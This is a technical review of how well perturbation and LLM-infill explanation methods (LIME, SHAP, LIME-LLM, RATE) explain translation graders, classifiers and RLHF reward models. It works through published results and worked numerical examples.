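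The best explanation method differed between the two graders. Attention weights scaled by gradients worked best for UniTE (average AUC 0.69), which reads all the sentences together. Looking for translated words without a close match in the reference worked best for COMET (AUC 0.68), which encodes each sentence separately.

But the same matching method reached 0.66 with XLM-R, the general language model COMET was built from, before any training on human ratings. At that stage XLM-R doesn't grade translations. Rei and colleagues take COMET's small improvement over this as a sign that training adapted the word representations to errors. Since almost all of the agreement with human marks was available without a grader, that agreement is hardly evidence of what made COMET lower a score.

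### Graders that mark errors themselves

Most later work skips the explanation step. *xCOMET* (2023) describes a move towards graders that give word-level errors a central role, and the xCOMET grader predicts both a score and the erroneous passages. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that every team that entered the 2025 error-marking task at WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, used a large language model. None of the entries it describes relied on LIME or SHAP.

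WMT (2026) made error marking the first of its evaluation tasks, and it automatically converts the submitted marks into quality scores. This reverses the 2021 procedure, which started from a score and looked for errors. Under one common scheme, the penalty is one point for a minor error and five for a major one. The total is the sum of these penalties, so each error's Shapley value is its own penalty and can be calculated without altering the text. But the penalties don't explain why the model marked those words.

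The error marks are often wrong. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) presents GemSpanEval, the best team entry in 2025, which had an average F1 of 13%. F1 combines the share of marks that are correct with the share of errors found. A second human annotator reached 47%, but the gap is misleading because some translations were in the wrong language or dialect, and annotators could mark the whole translation as an error. On English–Chinese, the second annotator reached only 12%.

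Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026), in *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, point out that the 2025 measure also gave long errors more weight than short ones. Their own measure weights all marked passages equally and gives partial credit for partial overlap. By this measure, human annotators scored between 28% and 44% when compared with each other on four older test sets, and the best of four language models from 2025 scored between 30% and 40%. Counting any overlap as a full match is a poor alternative, because systems can raise their scores by marking longer passages. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) still uses that rule for its main results, though it also checks them using other rules.

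Other methods have therefore replaced perturbation methods for finding translation errors. However, poor agreement with human error marks does not show whether perturbation methods faithfully explain a translation score.

### What a match proves

*Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats agreement with human explanations as a measure of plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness concerns the grader, and human marks contain no information about the grader. The same match or mismatch can arise in different ways:

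| | Explanation highlights the marked error | Explanation highlights other words |
|---|---|---|
| The error lowered the score | Explanation is right | Explanation is wrong |
| The error did not affect the score | Explanation is wrong | Explanation may be right |

Human marks show only which column of the table a case belongs in. The top row is more likely if the grader agrees well with human ratings, but Perrella and colleagues note that a score can be right for the wrong reason. If a grader misses one error and wrongly penalises another passage by the same amount, the total doesn't change.

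An example from Rei and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell whether the metric or the explanation is wrong. In a German translation about a couple "grabbing a bite to eat", the experts marked only "griffen", a literal rendering of "grabbing", as a major error. COMET gave the sentence 0.68, far below its average of 0.86 for that language pair, and the explanation highlighted words that the experts had accepted. Rei and colleagues call the low score faithful to the explanation. COMET may have penalised those words, or it may have penalised "griffen" and the explanation missed it.

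The same doubt affects Rei and colleagues' tests with planted errors. They corrupted correct translations to produce 2,609 examples with a wrong name, a wrong number, a reversed meaning or invented content. COMET's explanations often missed the first three kinds, and the researchers interpret this as a weakness in COMET. But the explanations only compare word representations and don't cover COMET's final layers. Two different numbers can have similar representations, and the final layers might still penalise the difference.

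The marked errors are also uncertain. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, found that the ranking of error-detection methods could change with the choice of a single annotator, and recommended using several. Even when annotators agree, they can't highlight a word that the translation left out, so in the 2021 task they marked the untranslated source word instead.

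### Planting an error and checking the score first

Researchers can separate the grader's mistakes from the explanation's by planting an error in a translation and checking the score before generating an explanation. They start with a translation x that several annotators consider correct, and change one word to make a fluent but wrong version x′. One corrupted example from Rei and colleagues changes "greatly affect Spain's tourism industry" to "greatly benefit" it. The grader scores both versions, and the fall in score is D = f(x) − f(x′).

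Any edit may lower the score, so D has to be compared with the effect of harmless edits, such as replacing the same word with a synonym. If D is no larger than those effects, the grader has missed the error, and an explanation that doesn't highlight it is not wrong for that reason. If D is clearly larger, the changed word caused the fall, and a faithful explanation should reflect this.

It is better to explain both versions and compare them than to explain x′ alone. Suppose i is the changed word, v and v′ are the value functions for the two versions, and $w_S$ is the usual Shapley weight. Any copy that lacks word i is the same text in both versions, so its score cancels:

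$$\phi_i(x)-\phi_i(x')=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}w_S\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v'(S\cup\{i\})\big]$$

This compares the right word with the wrong one, as the annotators do, so the gap left by deleting word i no longer matters. In the earlier example, deletion gives the right word 0.4 and the wrong word 0.1, and the error lowers the score by the difference, 0.3 points. The blank score also cancels, so by efficiency the changes in all the words' attributions add up to D. If the error lowers the score by the same amount however many other words are missing, the changed word accounts for all of D and the other attributions stay the same.

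The explanation will probably attribute part of the fall in score to other words. "Benefit" is wrong only because of the rest of the sentence, and a grader may not lower the score for it in a copy with half the words missing. A share below 100% for "benefit" therefore does not prove an artefact. But if the attribution of some distant word changes more than that of "benefit", the explanation has failed to locate the known cause of the fall.

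The errors that the grader missed are useful as a control. If an explanation highlights them as often as it highlights the errors that lowered the score, it must reflect something other than the score. Word matching with XLM-R could produce such an explanation, since it would highlight an unusual word whether or not any grader had penalised it.

Fomicheva, Specia and Aletras used a similar design. They inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped random words in half of a set of human translations, then trained a classifier to detect the damaged sentences. It reached an F1 of 0.97, so they could be fairly sure that it responded to the errors, and the wrong words did receive higher attributions in its later layers. However, they had trained the classifier on that particular kind of damage, and an ordinary grader might fail to detect much of it.

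Planted errors are also easier to find than natural ones. In the study by Rei and colleagues, explanations had up to nearly 30% better recall on some kinds of planted error than on errors experts had marked in real translations. Researchers can reverse the experiment for natural errors by correcting one marked word, confirming that the score rises, and comparing the explanations from before and after the correction. Existing edited translations are seldom suitable for this because editors change more than the error. In the Romanian–English test set, labels derived from editing covered 22% of the translated words, while the shared task's annotators had marked 13%.

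## Filling the gaps with text from a language model

Researchers have used language models to replace words in the altered copies of a text, instead of leaving gaps or inserting placeholders. The copies then read like ordinary text, but the words supplied by the generator (the language model filling the gaps) can affect the attributions. The tests so far have used text classifiers, not graders.

### Averaging over likely words

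Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, replaced one word at a time with BERT's suggestions. Their method, input marginalisation, averages the classifier's output over the suggestions and weights each one by its probability. If $x_{-i}$ is the text without word i, the average is

$$\bar f_{-i}=\sum_{w}p(w\mid x_{-i})\,f(x_{-i},w)$$

The attribution is the log-odds of f(x) minus the log-odds of this average. BERT's vocabulary has more than 30,000 tokens, so Kim and colleagues skipped any with a probability of 0.00001 or less.

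In one example, a classifier gives "It's also, clearly, great fun" a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. Replacing it with "not" lowers the probability to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002 in that position, so it lowers the average weighted by BERT's probabilities by about 0.001. Over 500 explanations, words that people had labelled neutral received an average attribution of 0.053 with BERT's replacements and 0.175 with padding.

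The main problem is that BERT often suggests the word that was there before. Let p be the probability it gives the original word, and m the average output over all the other suggestions. Then

$$f(x)-\bar f_{-i}=(1-p)\,\big[f(x)-m\big]$$

In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) found that BERT's top suggestion was the original word for 49% to 65% of tokens, depending on the dataset. In those cases BERT gave the original word an average probability of 0.81 to 0.86, so averaging over its suggestions leaves less than a fifth of the difference in output that other words would make. The log-odds scale stretches differences near 0 and 1, so the attribution can shrink less there, but it still approaches zero as the original word's probability approaches 1. In "hot air balloons", BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997, and the word's attribution stayed near zero even when Pham and colleagues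 randomised the classifier's final layer.

Someone who prefers a conditional value function could defend this result, because a word the context already implies adds no information. But Kim and colleagues wanted to know how much each word contributes to the prediction, and a classifier can depend heavily on a predictable word.

Removing several words together reduces the problem. Suppose any one word of "hot air balloons" is enough for the generator to restore the other two. Removing one word at a time then never changes the output, so all three words get zero. A Shapley value also counts the copies that lack all three, so each word gets a third of the phrase's effect, even if the classifier uses only "balloons".

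Kim and colleagues tested input marginalisation by replacing the highest-ranked words with BERT's suggestions, and it beat methods that use padding or an "unknown word" token. Pham and colleagues reproduced this result, but when they deleted the words instead, input marginalisation came last and leave-one-out came first. Each method did best when the test altered words the same way it did, which is the circularity Ju and colleagues described. In tests that retrained the classifier without the highest-ranked words, input marginalisation was never significantly better than leave-one-out.

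Deleting one word lowered the classifiers' accuracy by only 1 to 5 points, but accuracy fell by 16 to 26 points on LIME's copies, which lack about half their words. Pham and colleagues therefore had BERT fill LIME's gaps too, using only its top suggestion for each. To compare this version with ordinary LIME, they removed the 30% of words that each ranked highest from the film reviews in SST-2 and retrained the classifier. Accuracy fell to 70.8% with the filled version's ranking and 77.5% with ordinary LIME's, so the filled version had found more informative words. The test deleted words without filling the gaps, so the filled version's advantage cannot come from being tested with its own method of removing words. But filling the gaps did not improve agreement with the words that people had highlighted.

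### From free paraphrase to LIME-LLM

Newer language models can rewrite a whole sentence. *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) uses one to generate the altered copies for LIME, and allows words that were not in the original. Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues argue that copies made only from subsets of the original words may miss the classifier's decision boundary, where its prediction changes, and may all belong to one class. *LLiMe* therefore generates copies from every class. It also reports which edits would most change the prediction.

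A free paraphrase makes it hard to tell which change mattered. If "Boil the egg for ten minutes" becomes "Just leave it bubbling away for a while", the tone, the wording and the cooking time all change at once. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) make this objection to LLiMe in *LIME-LLM* and propose a stricter procedure.

LIME-LLM first chooses a mask, then has the generator write exactly one text for it, changing only the masked words. Each text therefore corresponds to a known set of kept words, which the linear surrogate needs.

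The generator fills the gaps under one of two instructions. A neutral infill should preserve the predicted label, perhaps by replacing "terrible" with "dreadful" in "The film was terrible". A boundary infill should change the label, perhaps by using "great" instead. Mihaila and colleagues use neutral infills to test whether the kept words can sustain the prediction, and boundary infills to find where it changes. For boundary infills, they prefer to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, because this gives the generator more opportunity to change the label. The prompt also forbids synonyms for these words, since language models tend to write fluent text that leaves the label unchanged.

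The classifier then scores the texts, and LIME-LLM weights each one by its closeness to the original:

$$\pi(x')=\tfrac12\big[\cos_{\text{words}}(x,x')+\cos_{\text{meaning}}(x,x')\big]$$

The first term measures shared words, and the second compares sentence embeddings. Mihaila and colleagues combine them because word overlap alone misses changes in meaning. A weighted linear regression then gives the attributions, as in LIME.

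The method uses only 20 texts for each explanation, ten of each kind, while LIME uses about 5,000. According to Mihaila and colleagues, controlled infills need fewer samples than free paraphrases, and a small batch keeps the generator closer to its instructions. One call to Claude Sonnet 4.5 produces all 20. But an average SST sentence has about 20 tokens, so the regression has about as many coefficients as samples. The choice between explanations that fit equally well must therefore depend heavily on the regression's complexity penalty.

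### A comparison with human highlights

Mihaila and colleagues explained a BERT classifier's predictions for 50 texts from each of three datasets: SST-2, CoLA (sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable) and HateXplain (social media posts labelled hateful, offensive or normal). They used only correct predictions, to study the classifier's valid reasoning rather than its mistakes. They also left out acceptable sentences and normal posts, because people mostly want to know why a system has flagged something.

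The next table gives the ROC-AUC, the same measure as the AUC in the translation task, but computed against words that people highlighted instead of marked errors. A random ranking again gets about 0.5. Integrated gradients needs access to the classifier's internals, and Partition SHAP is a version of SHAP that removes groups of neighbouring tokens together.

| Method | SST-2 | HateXplain | CoLA |
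|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues report that LIME-LLM improves on LIME by 135% on CoLA, from 0.255 to 0.598. They attribute LIME's low score to broken sentences that provide no signal about grammar. But a ranking with no signal would score about 0.5, and LIME put the wrong word first in three quarters of the pairs. This result was consistent over 30 random seeds, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.002. Reversing LIME's rankings would give 0.745 on CoLA and 0.664 on HateXplain, both higher than LIME-LLM's scores.

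A software default could have reversed the rankings. According to the LIME documentation, the function for listing an explanation uses class 1 unless the user asks for another. In CoLA, class 1 is "acceptable", but every test sentence was unacceptable. With two classes, switching from one to the other reverses the sign of every attribution. In HateXplain, class 1 is "normal", according to the dataset's page on Hugging Face (a site for sharing models and data), and the test left out that class. SST-2 had equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the default would reverse half the rankings and bring the average close to 0.5, which matches the reported result.

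This explanation is an inference from the scores. Deleting words can also produce a ranking worse than chance, as it may have done for Russian–German translation. But Partition SHAP also removes words, and it scored above 0.5 on both CoLA and HateXplain. Rerunning LIME for the predicted class would show whether the explanation is correct.

Until then, Partition SHAP is a fairer comparison. LIME-LLM beats it by 0.15 on SST-2, 0.11 on HateXplain and 0.05 on CoLA. These are respectable gains, though 50 texts per dataset is a small sample. SHAP scored higher on SST-2 on a second measure, the area under the precision–recall curve, with 0.455 against 0.425. Mihaila and colleagues suggest that infills spread importance over phrases, while people often highlight single words.

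LLiMe's scores are also below 0.5. It beats LIME on CoLA, but its score of 0.391 doesn't support Mihaila and colleagues' inference that any fluent alteration is better than broken text. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because safety filters blocked toxic paraphrases.

The mixed closeness weight made little difference. Mihaila and colleagues say it consistently improved the results, but in their figures it scored highest only on HateXplain. Word overlap alone did better on CoLA (0.622 against 0.598), and embeddings alone did better on SST-2 (0.697 against 0.681).

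### Attributions that reflect the generator's choices

The neutral and boundary instructions can give the same mask two very different scores. Let q(z) be the share of texts with mask z that use the boundary instruction, and let $f_N(z)$ and $f_B(z)$ be the average scores under the neutral and boundary instructions. The average score for the mask is

$$\mathbb{E}[f\mid z]=(1-q(z))\,f_N(z)+q(z)\,f_B(z)$$

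Suppose the generator always succeeds, so every neutral infill scores a and every boundary infill scores b. The average becomes $a-(a-b)\,q(z)$. The surrogate then fits q(z), which reflects only which words the method masked for boundary infills, the ones meant to change the label. If the method chose masks the same way for both instructions, q(z) would be constant and every attribution would be zero. LIME-LLM preferentially masks apparently important words for boundary infills, so those words tend to get large attributions whether or not the classifier depends on them.

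For example, suppose a grader of the egg reply checks only the cooking time, but the generator also considers the cold water important.

| Text | "Ten minutes" kept | "Cold water" kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |
| Neutral infill: "twelve minutes" | No | Yes | 0.9 |
| Boundary infill: "two minutes" and "hot water" | No | No | 0.2 |

The linear function that fits these three scores gives "cold water" an attribution of 0.7 and "ten minutes" zero, the opposite of what the grader does. Adding a copy that changes only "cold water", and weighting all four scores equally, gives each phrase 0.35, so half of the effect still goes to "cold water", which the grader does not check.

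The generator does not always change the verdict. McAleese and Keane (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, tested five methods for changing a BERT classifier's verdict with minimal edits. Methods based on large language models produced the most natural text but often failed to change the verdict. These failures are useful in LIME-LLM because they show that the classifier does not depend on the words the generator treated as important. With only ten boundary infills per text, though, there may be few such failures.

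Replacing the generator while keeping the same classifier also changed the results. With GPT-4.1 in place of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ROC-AUC on SST-2 fell from 0.681 to 0.578. With Gemini 3 Flash, it rose from 0.626 to 0.659 on HateXplain and fell from 0.598 to 0.544 on CoLA. Mihaila and colleagues call the method robust because every version beat LIME, but LIME is a doubtful baseline here.

Agreement with human highlights measures plausibility, and it's a particularly weak test of faithfulness when a language model helps produce the explanation. While developing their prompts, Mihaila and colleagues had an earlier Claude model highlight the words that justified a label. On SST-2 it reached an F1 of 0.69 against human highlights without using the BERT classifier. A method that mostly reproduced Claude's highlights could therefore do well in their test. The human highlights may also not be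 fully independent of language models. The main text describes two people labelling the SST-2 and CoLA test texts independently, but an appendix describes them verifying highlights that a language model had generated.

Mihaila and colleagues chose human highlights to measure agreement in meaning. This requires careful annotation, so they accepted a small test set. Testing only correct predictions makes it more likely that the classifier used sensible words, but the newsgroup classifier in the original LIME paper was usually right even though it relied on irrelevant words.

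A classifier trained to depend on planted words, like the one Zhou and Shah built, would be a better test of the generator's influence than a randomised classifier. The generator would treat sentiment words as important, and only a faithful explanation would highlight the planted ones. Randomising the classifier would not expose the generator's influence, because a random classifier's labels would not follow the generator's attempts to keep or change them.

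### Leaving the calculation to a language model

*Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (2026) used GPT-4o to choose which tokens to mask and to calculate the attributions, but filled each gap with a mask token instead of text written by the model. The researchers explained a classifier's predictions of whether 200 medical studies were methodologically rigorous.

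The faithfulness score is the average change in the classifier's output as tokens are masked in order of importance. A change counts as positive only if it is in the direction that the explanation predicted. Partition SHAP scored 0.222 and integrated gradients 0.225. GPT-4o scored 0.025 when given only token positions and 0.029 when also given the tokens. The test favours methods that use masks, but GPT-4o used them too, so this cannot explain its low scores.

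GPT-4o apparently could not combine the masking results into consistent numbers, even though it had enough data and defined importance sensibly, as the change in predicted probability. It saw the effect of masking every token separately, plus 100 to 300 combinations, while SHAP needed only 86 altered copies for a text of 512 tokens. LIME-LLM avoids this weakness because it calculates its attributions with a regression.

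The medical researchers also checked for reversed signs, a check that would have been useful in the LIME-LLM study. GPT-4o often gave negative attributions to tokens that raised the probability of "rigorous", so the researchers reversed every sign and repeated the test. The scores fell to −0.019 and −0.028, which ruled out a simple sign error.

### Infilled answers and their grades

Infilling has a clear advantage for graders because every altered copy can be a complete answer. This should matter most for LIME and Shapley values, which remove many units at once. But graded answers are often much longer than the sentences in these tests, and Mihaila and colleagues have not tested their method on long texts. BERT restored the original word more often in Pham and colleagues' longest texts, which averaged 299 tokens, than in their shortest, which averaged 20. A longer answer gives the generator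 more clues to the original word, and a newer generator is probably better at using them.

The generator may also fill the gap with the correct answer. Suppose a reply to the egg question scores 0.9 with the right cooking time and 0.3 with a wrong one, and the generator fills the gap correctly nine times out of ten. Infilled replies then score 0.84 on average. In a leave-one-out explanation, the right time gets an attribution of 0.9 − 0.84 = 0.06, while a wrong time gets 0.3 − 0.84 = −0.54. The large negative attributions for errors are useful for finding faults, but correct facts get almost no attribution. A generator that filled the gap correctly less often would give the right time a larger attribution for the same reply and grader.

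If the method removes the whole answer, the generator writes a new one from the question. For Shapley values, v(∅) is then the average grade of the generator's answers, and the attributions add up to the graded answer's score minus that average. That average is a more natural reference point than the grade of an empty page, but it depends on the generator. If the answer scores 0.7 and the generator's answers average 0.9, the attributions add up to −0.2, and a fairly good answer appears to consist mostly of faults.

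Neutral and boundary infills suit a pass/fail grader or a judge that picks the better of two answers, because both give a verdict that can be kept or changed. A reward model gives a score with no natural boundary, so the user would have to choose a threshold or use only one kind of infill. Infills can also change an answer's length and style, and a grader may respond to those changes. Rewriting the text twice can cancel some of this effect, because both versions that the grader compares then have the generator's style. A generator that refuses to rewrite toxic posts will probably also refuse to rewrite many of the answers that harmful-content graders are meant to catch.

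## Reward models: masked tokens and double rewriting

A person usually reads an attribution and may notice if it looks odd. Koo and colleagues instead use SHAP or LIME values in training to help decide how much of a response's reward each token receives. An artefact in those values then affects what the model learns to write, even if nobody looks at the explanation.

Besides masking words, researchers can study a reward model by having a language model rewrite whole responses to change one quality, such as length or sentiment. They then measure how much the change affects the reward on average. The rewriting also changes other things, and a second rewrite can correct for some of them.

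### A reward for every token

In ordinary training with a reward model, a language model writes a complete response and gets one score at the end. It has to learn from many such scores which of its token choices were good. Koo and colleagues want to give it more guidance by dividing the score among the tokens.

They illustrate the calculation with the response "I like apples" and made-up scores. A mask token replaces each removed word.

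| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| I | 0.3 |
| like | 0.5 |
| apples | 1.2 |
| I, like | 0.9 |
| I, apples | 1.3 |
| like, apples | 1.7 |
| All three | 2.1 |

The Shapley values are 0.32 for "I", 0.62 for "like" and 1.17 for "apples". Real responses have too many tokens to compute Shapley values exactly, so Koo and colleagues use Owen values, which switch blocks of tokens on and off together. The number of calls to the reward model then grows with the square of the response's length. In general, Owen values only approximate Shapley values, although Koo and colleagues write that the two give the same result.

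The attributions do not become rewards directly. A softmax function first converts them into positive shares that add up to 1, and each token gets its share of the response's score r:

$$r_i=\frac{e^{\phi_i}}{\sum_j e^{\phi_j}}\;r$$

The three words get shares of 21%, 29% and 50%, or rewards of 0.45, 0.60 and 1.05.

The softmax removes artefacts that come from a change in the blank text's score, because such a change shifts every attribution by the same amount and leaves the shares unchanged. But an artefact that adds δ to a single token's attribution multiplies its share, relative to the others, by $e^{\delta}$, so an artefact of 0.7 doubles it. The softmax also discards the signs of the attributions. If the response's total is positive, a token that lowered the score still gets a positive reward. If the total is negative, the token with the highest attribution gets the largest penalty.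 A reward model's zero is arbitrary, so differences in response quality don't justify treating totals above and below it so differently.

### Searching for the right mixture

Because the attributions are noisy, Koo and colleagues mix them with the ordinary reward at the end of the response. In some experiments they also add shares based on the reward model's attention weights. They choose the mixture weights, which add up to 1, by Bayesian optimisation.

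Each trial of the search trains the language model briefly on 80 responses with one set of weights, then measures the average reward on held-out validation prompts. The first five trials use weights spread across the range of possibilities. After that, a statistical model called a Gaussian process predicts the result for untried weights and the uncertainty of that prediction, and the search tries the most promising set. After 25 trials, a full training run uses the best weights found.

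This search can reduce SHAP's overall influence, but it can't identify which tokens have misleading attributions. It also selects for high reward, which mixtures of unfaithful attributions could achieve.

The experiments used two prompt datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and trained models with 7 and 3 billion parameters. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the trained model's response to one from the same model before this training.

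| Training signal | HH-RLHF reward | HH-RLHF win rate | UltraFeedback reward | UltraFeedback win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward at the end | 5.94 | 48.7% | 4.35 | 57.6% |
| Attention | 6.24 | 51.4% | 4.42 | 61.4% |
| SHAP, fixed weight | 5.91 | 54.0% | 4.46 | 53.8% |
| LIME, fixed weight | 5.86 | 54.4% | 4.46 | 59.2% |
| SHAP, searched weight | 5.99 | 55.8% | 4.37 | 60.8% |
| LIME, searched weight | 6.26 | 57.6% | 4.37 | 56.7% |
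| SHAP and LIME, searched | 6.58 | 56.3% | 4.51 | 64.8% |
| SHAP, LIME and attention, searched | 5.74 | 51.0% | 4.44 | 59.6% |

SHAP and LIME together did best on three of the four measures. With a fixed weight of 0.8, SHAP alone raised the win rate on one dataset and lowered it on the other. Adding attention to the best mixture made it worse on every measure, although the search could have given attention a weight of zero. Koo and colleagues attribute this to running too few trials for the larger search. Many of the differences are small. Only one win rate, measured on part of the benchmark, has a margin of error, which is about four points either way.

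Even a clear improvement in training would not show that the attributions were faithful, because spreading a reward over a response may help however the reward is divided. The comparison therefore needs a run that divides the reward evenly. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes one. Its method is similar, but it uses the Shapley values themselves as rewards, without a softmax, and replaces removed text with empty spaces. The units are tokens, phrases or sentences, depending on the length of the response. The table shows the average reward on test prompts.

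| Task | One reward at the end | Even division | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Dividing the reward by Shapley values worked better than dividing it evenly on all three tasks, so it matters where the reward goes. Judges also preferred the resulting summaries to those from ordinary training in 61.2% of comparisons, and the instruction responses in 56.3%. The attributions must therefore contain useful information, though some could still be artefacts. The method depends on the reward model scoring partial text meaningfully, which Cao and colleagues name as a limitation.

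### How an artefact could teach the wrong lesson

Both papers argue that dividing the reward this way doesn't change which behaviour is best. They rely on a 1999 theorem, which covers a bonus at each step equal to the increase in some quantity that depends only on the situation reached so far. Shapley values don't meet this condition, because the Shapley value of an opening sentence depends on sentences the model has yet to write.

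There is still a weaker guarantee that the response with the highest original score earns the most total reward, because the rewards for a complete response add up to its original score. However, both papers use PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that normally credits a token only with the rewards that arrive from that token onwards. If the choice of ending moves reward to or from the opening, PPO does not credit the ending with that change.

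This can go wrong with the reply about boiling an egg. Suppose the model has written "Boil the egg for ten minutes." and can continue with either of two sentences. The blank reply scores 0.

| | "Then cool it in cold water." | "Eggs are rich in protein." |
|---|---|---|
| Score of full reply | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Score of opening alone | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Score of ending alone | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Reward for opening | 0.75 | 0.60 |
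| Reward for ending | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The sentence about cold water makes the better reply, but the sentence about protein earns the larger reward at the point where the model chooses. This happens because the reward model gives a low score to "Then cool it in cold water" on its own, where "then" and "it" refer to nothing. If that fragment had scored 0.50, the cold water sentence would have earned 0.30, more than the protein sentence.

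A model trained on such rewards could learn to write sentences that make sense in isolation, with few pronouns and little connection between them. Giving part of the score at the end, as both methods allow, reduces this risk. In this example, the better ending receives more reward once less than two thirds of the score is distributed as Shapley values. Researchers who track only the total reward would see the artefact as slow learning and have no sign of its cause.

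Some ways of dividing a reward avoid partial text. In *ShapE-GRPO*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) object that token-level Shapley values depend on token order, and divide the reward among the suggestions in a list instead. The reward for the list is the score of its best suggestion. If three suggestions score 5, 4 and 3, their Shapley values are 2.5, 1.5 and 1.0. Any subset of the list is itself an ordinary list, and its reward follows from scores that are already known. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) trains a small network, together with the language model, to divide each sentence's reward among its tokens, so this step requires no masked copies, but the resulting shares do not explain the reward model.

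### The effect of a quality on the reward

Worries about a reward model often concern a particular quality of the responses. For example, the model may reward length whether or not it is useful. Token attributions don't test this well, because no single token makes a response long. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect of such qualities, called attributes.

Let W be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it does not. For a prompt X, let Y(1) and Y(0) be two versions of a response that differ in the attribute and in nothing else. The average treatment effect, a term from statistics, is the average difference in reward between them:

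$$\mathrm{ATE}=\mathbb{E}\big[R(X,Y(1))-R(X,Y(0))\big]$$

The same average is called the effect on the treated (ATT) when taken over only the responses that originally had the attribute, and the effect on the untreated (ATU) when taken over those that lacked it. The two can differ, since removing an attribute might lower a reward model's score more than adding it raises the score.

No dataset contains the same response both with and without the attribute. The naive estimator therefore compares different responses, subtracting the average reward of those without the attribute from the average of those with it. This mixes up the effects of qualities that tend to occur together. If helpful responses are usually longer, a reward model that responds only to length will appear to reward helpfulness.

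The single-rewrite estimator has a language model produce the missing version. Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o, with instructions to change the attribute and nothing else. Write Re(y, w) for a rewrite of response y that gives the attribute the value w. For a response that has the attribute, the estimate is

$$R(x,y)-R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

This removes the differences between unrelated responses, but the rewriter doesn't follow its instructions perfectly. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to shorten a film review, it also removed stray formatting code. It corrects typing errors without being asked and tends towards a slightly formal tone. The estimate includes the effect of these changes on the reward model's score.

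### Why a second rewrite helps

The double-rewrite estimator rewrites the rewrite, to restore the original value of the attribute, and leaves the original response out of the comparison:

$$R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big)-R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

For a response without the attribute, it subtracts the reward of Re(Re(y, 1), 0) from the reward of Re(y, 1). In both cases it compares two texts that the rewriter produced, so both have the rewriter's spelling, formatting and tone.

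Suppose a positive film review with typing errors scores 2.0. Rewriting it as a negative review also removes the errors, and the result scores 1.8. Rewriting that negative version as a positive review, still without errors, gives a score of 2.5.

| Comparison | Calculation | Estimated effect of positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Single rewrite | 2.0 − 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Double rewrite | 2.5 − 1.8 | 0.7 |

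The single comparison is between a positive review with typing errors and a negative review without them. The original and final texts are both positive, so the gap of 0.5 between them shows that the typing errors lower the score by 0.5, which hides most of the effect of sentiment in the single comparison.

For a negative review with the same errors, the single comparison is too high instead of too low. If the review scores 1.3 and its clean positive rewrite scores 2.5, the difference is 1.2. Averaging 0.2 and 1.2 gives the correct 0.7. A single rewrite can therefore work well on average if both kinds of review are equally common and equally messy. It fails when messiness is correlated with the attribute, as it often is in real data.

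Reber and colleagues prove that the double-rewrite estimator is correct on average under two assumptions. They divide a response's other properties into those that rewriting preserves, such as topic and language (Z), and those it may change, such as spelling and wording (ξ).

The assumption of additivity is that the changeable properties contribute a separate amount to the reward:

$$R=R_{W,Z}(x,W,Z)+R_\xi(x,\xi)$$

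The effect of sentiment on the reward may vary by topic, but a typing error must lower the reward by the same amount in a positive review as in a negative one. The other assumption is that the spelling, wording and similar features of each rewrite are drawn at random from one distribution, which may depend on the rewriter but not on the text being rewritten or the direction of the rewrite.

Under these assumptions, the average of $R_\xi$ is the same for the first rewrite and the second. It cancels when we subtract, which leaves

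$$R_{W,Z}(x,1,Z)-R_{W,Z}(x,0,Z)$$

This is also the difference between the two ideal versions of the response, since they share the same ξ. Averaging over responses gives unbiased estimates of all three effects. If rewards are bounded, the responses are sampled independently, and both kinds of response occur, the estimates are also consistent, meaning they approach the true effects as the sample grows. The typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where n is the number of responses.

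The procedure was also cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### Tests with planted correlations

To test the estimators against a known effect, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should barely change a reward model's score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They then added typing errors only to the reviews that start with one. In one example with errors in 30% of the words, the original scored −7.6 and both rewrites scored −5.6. Comparing the original with a rewrite gives an effect of −2.0 for starting with a vowel, while comparing the two rewrites gives 0.

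As the researchers added more errors, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more and more negative. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

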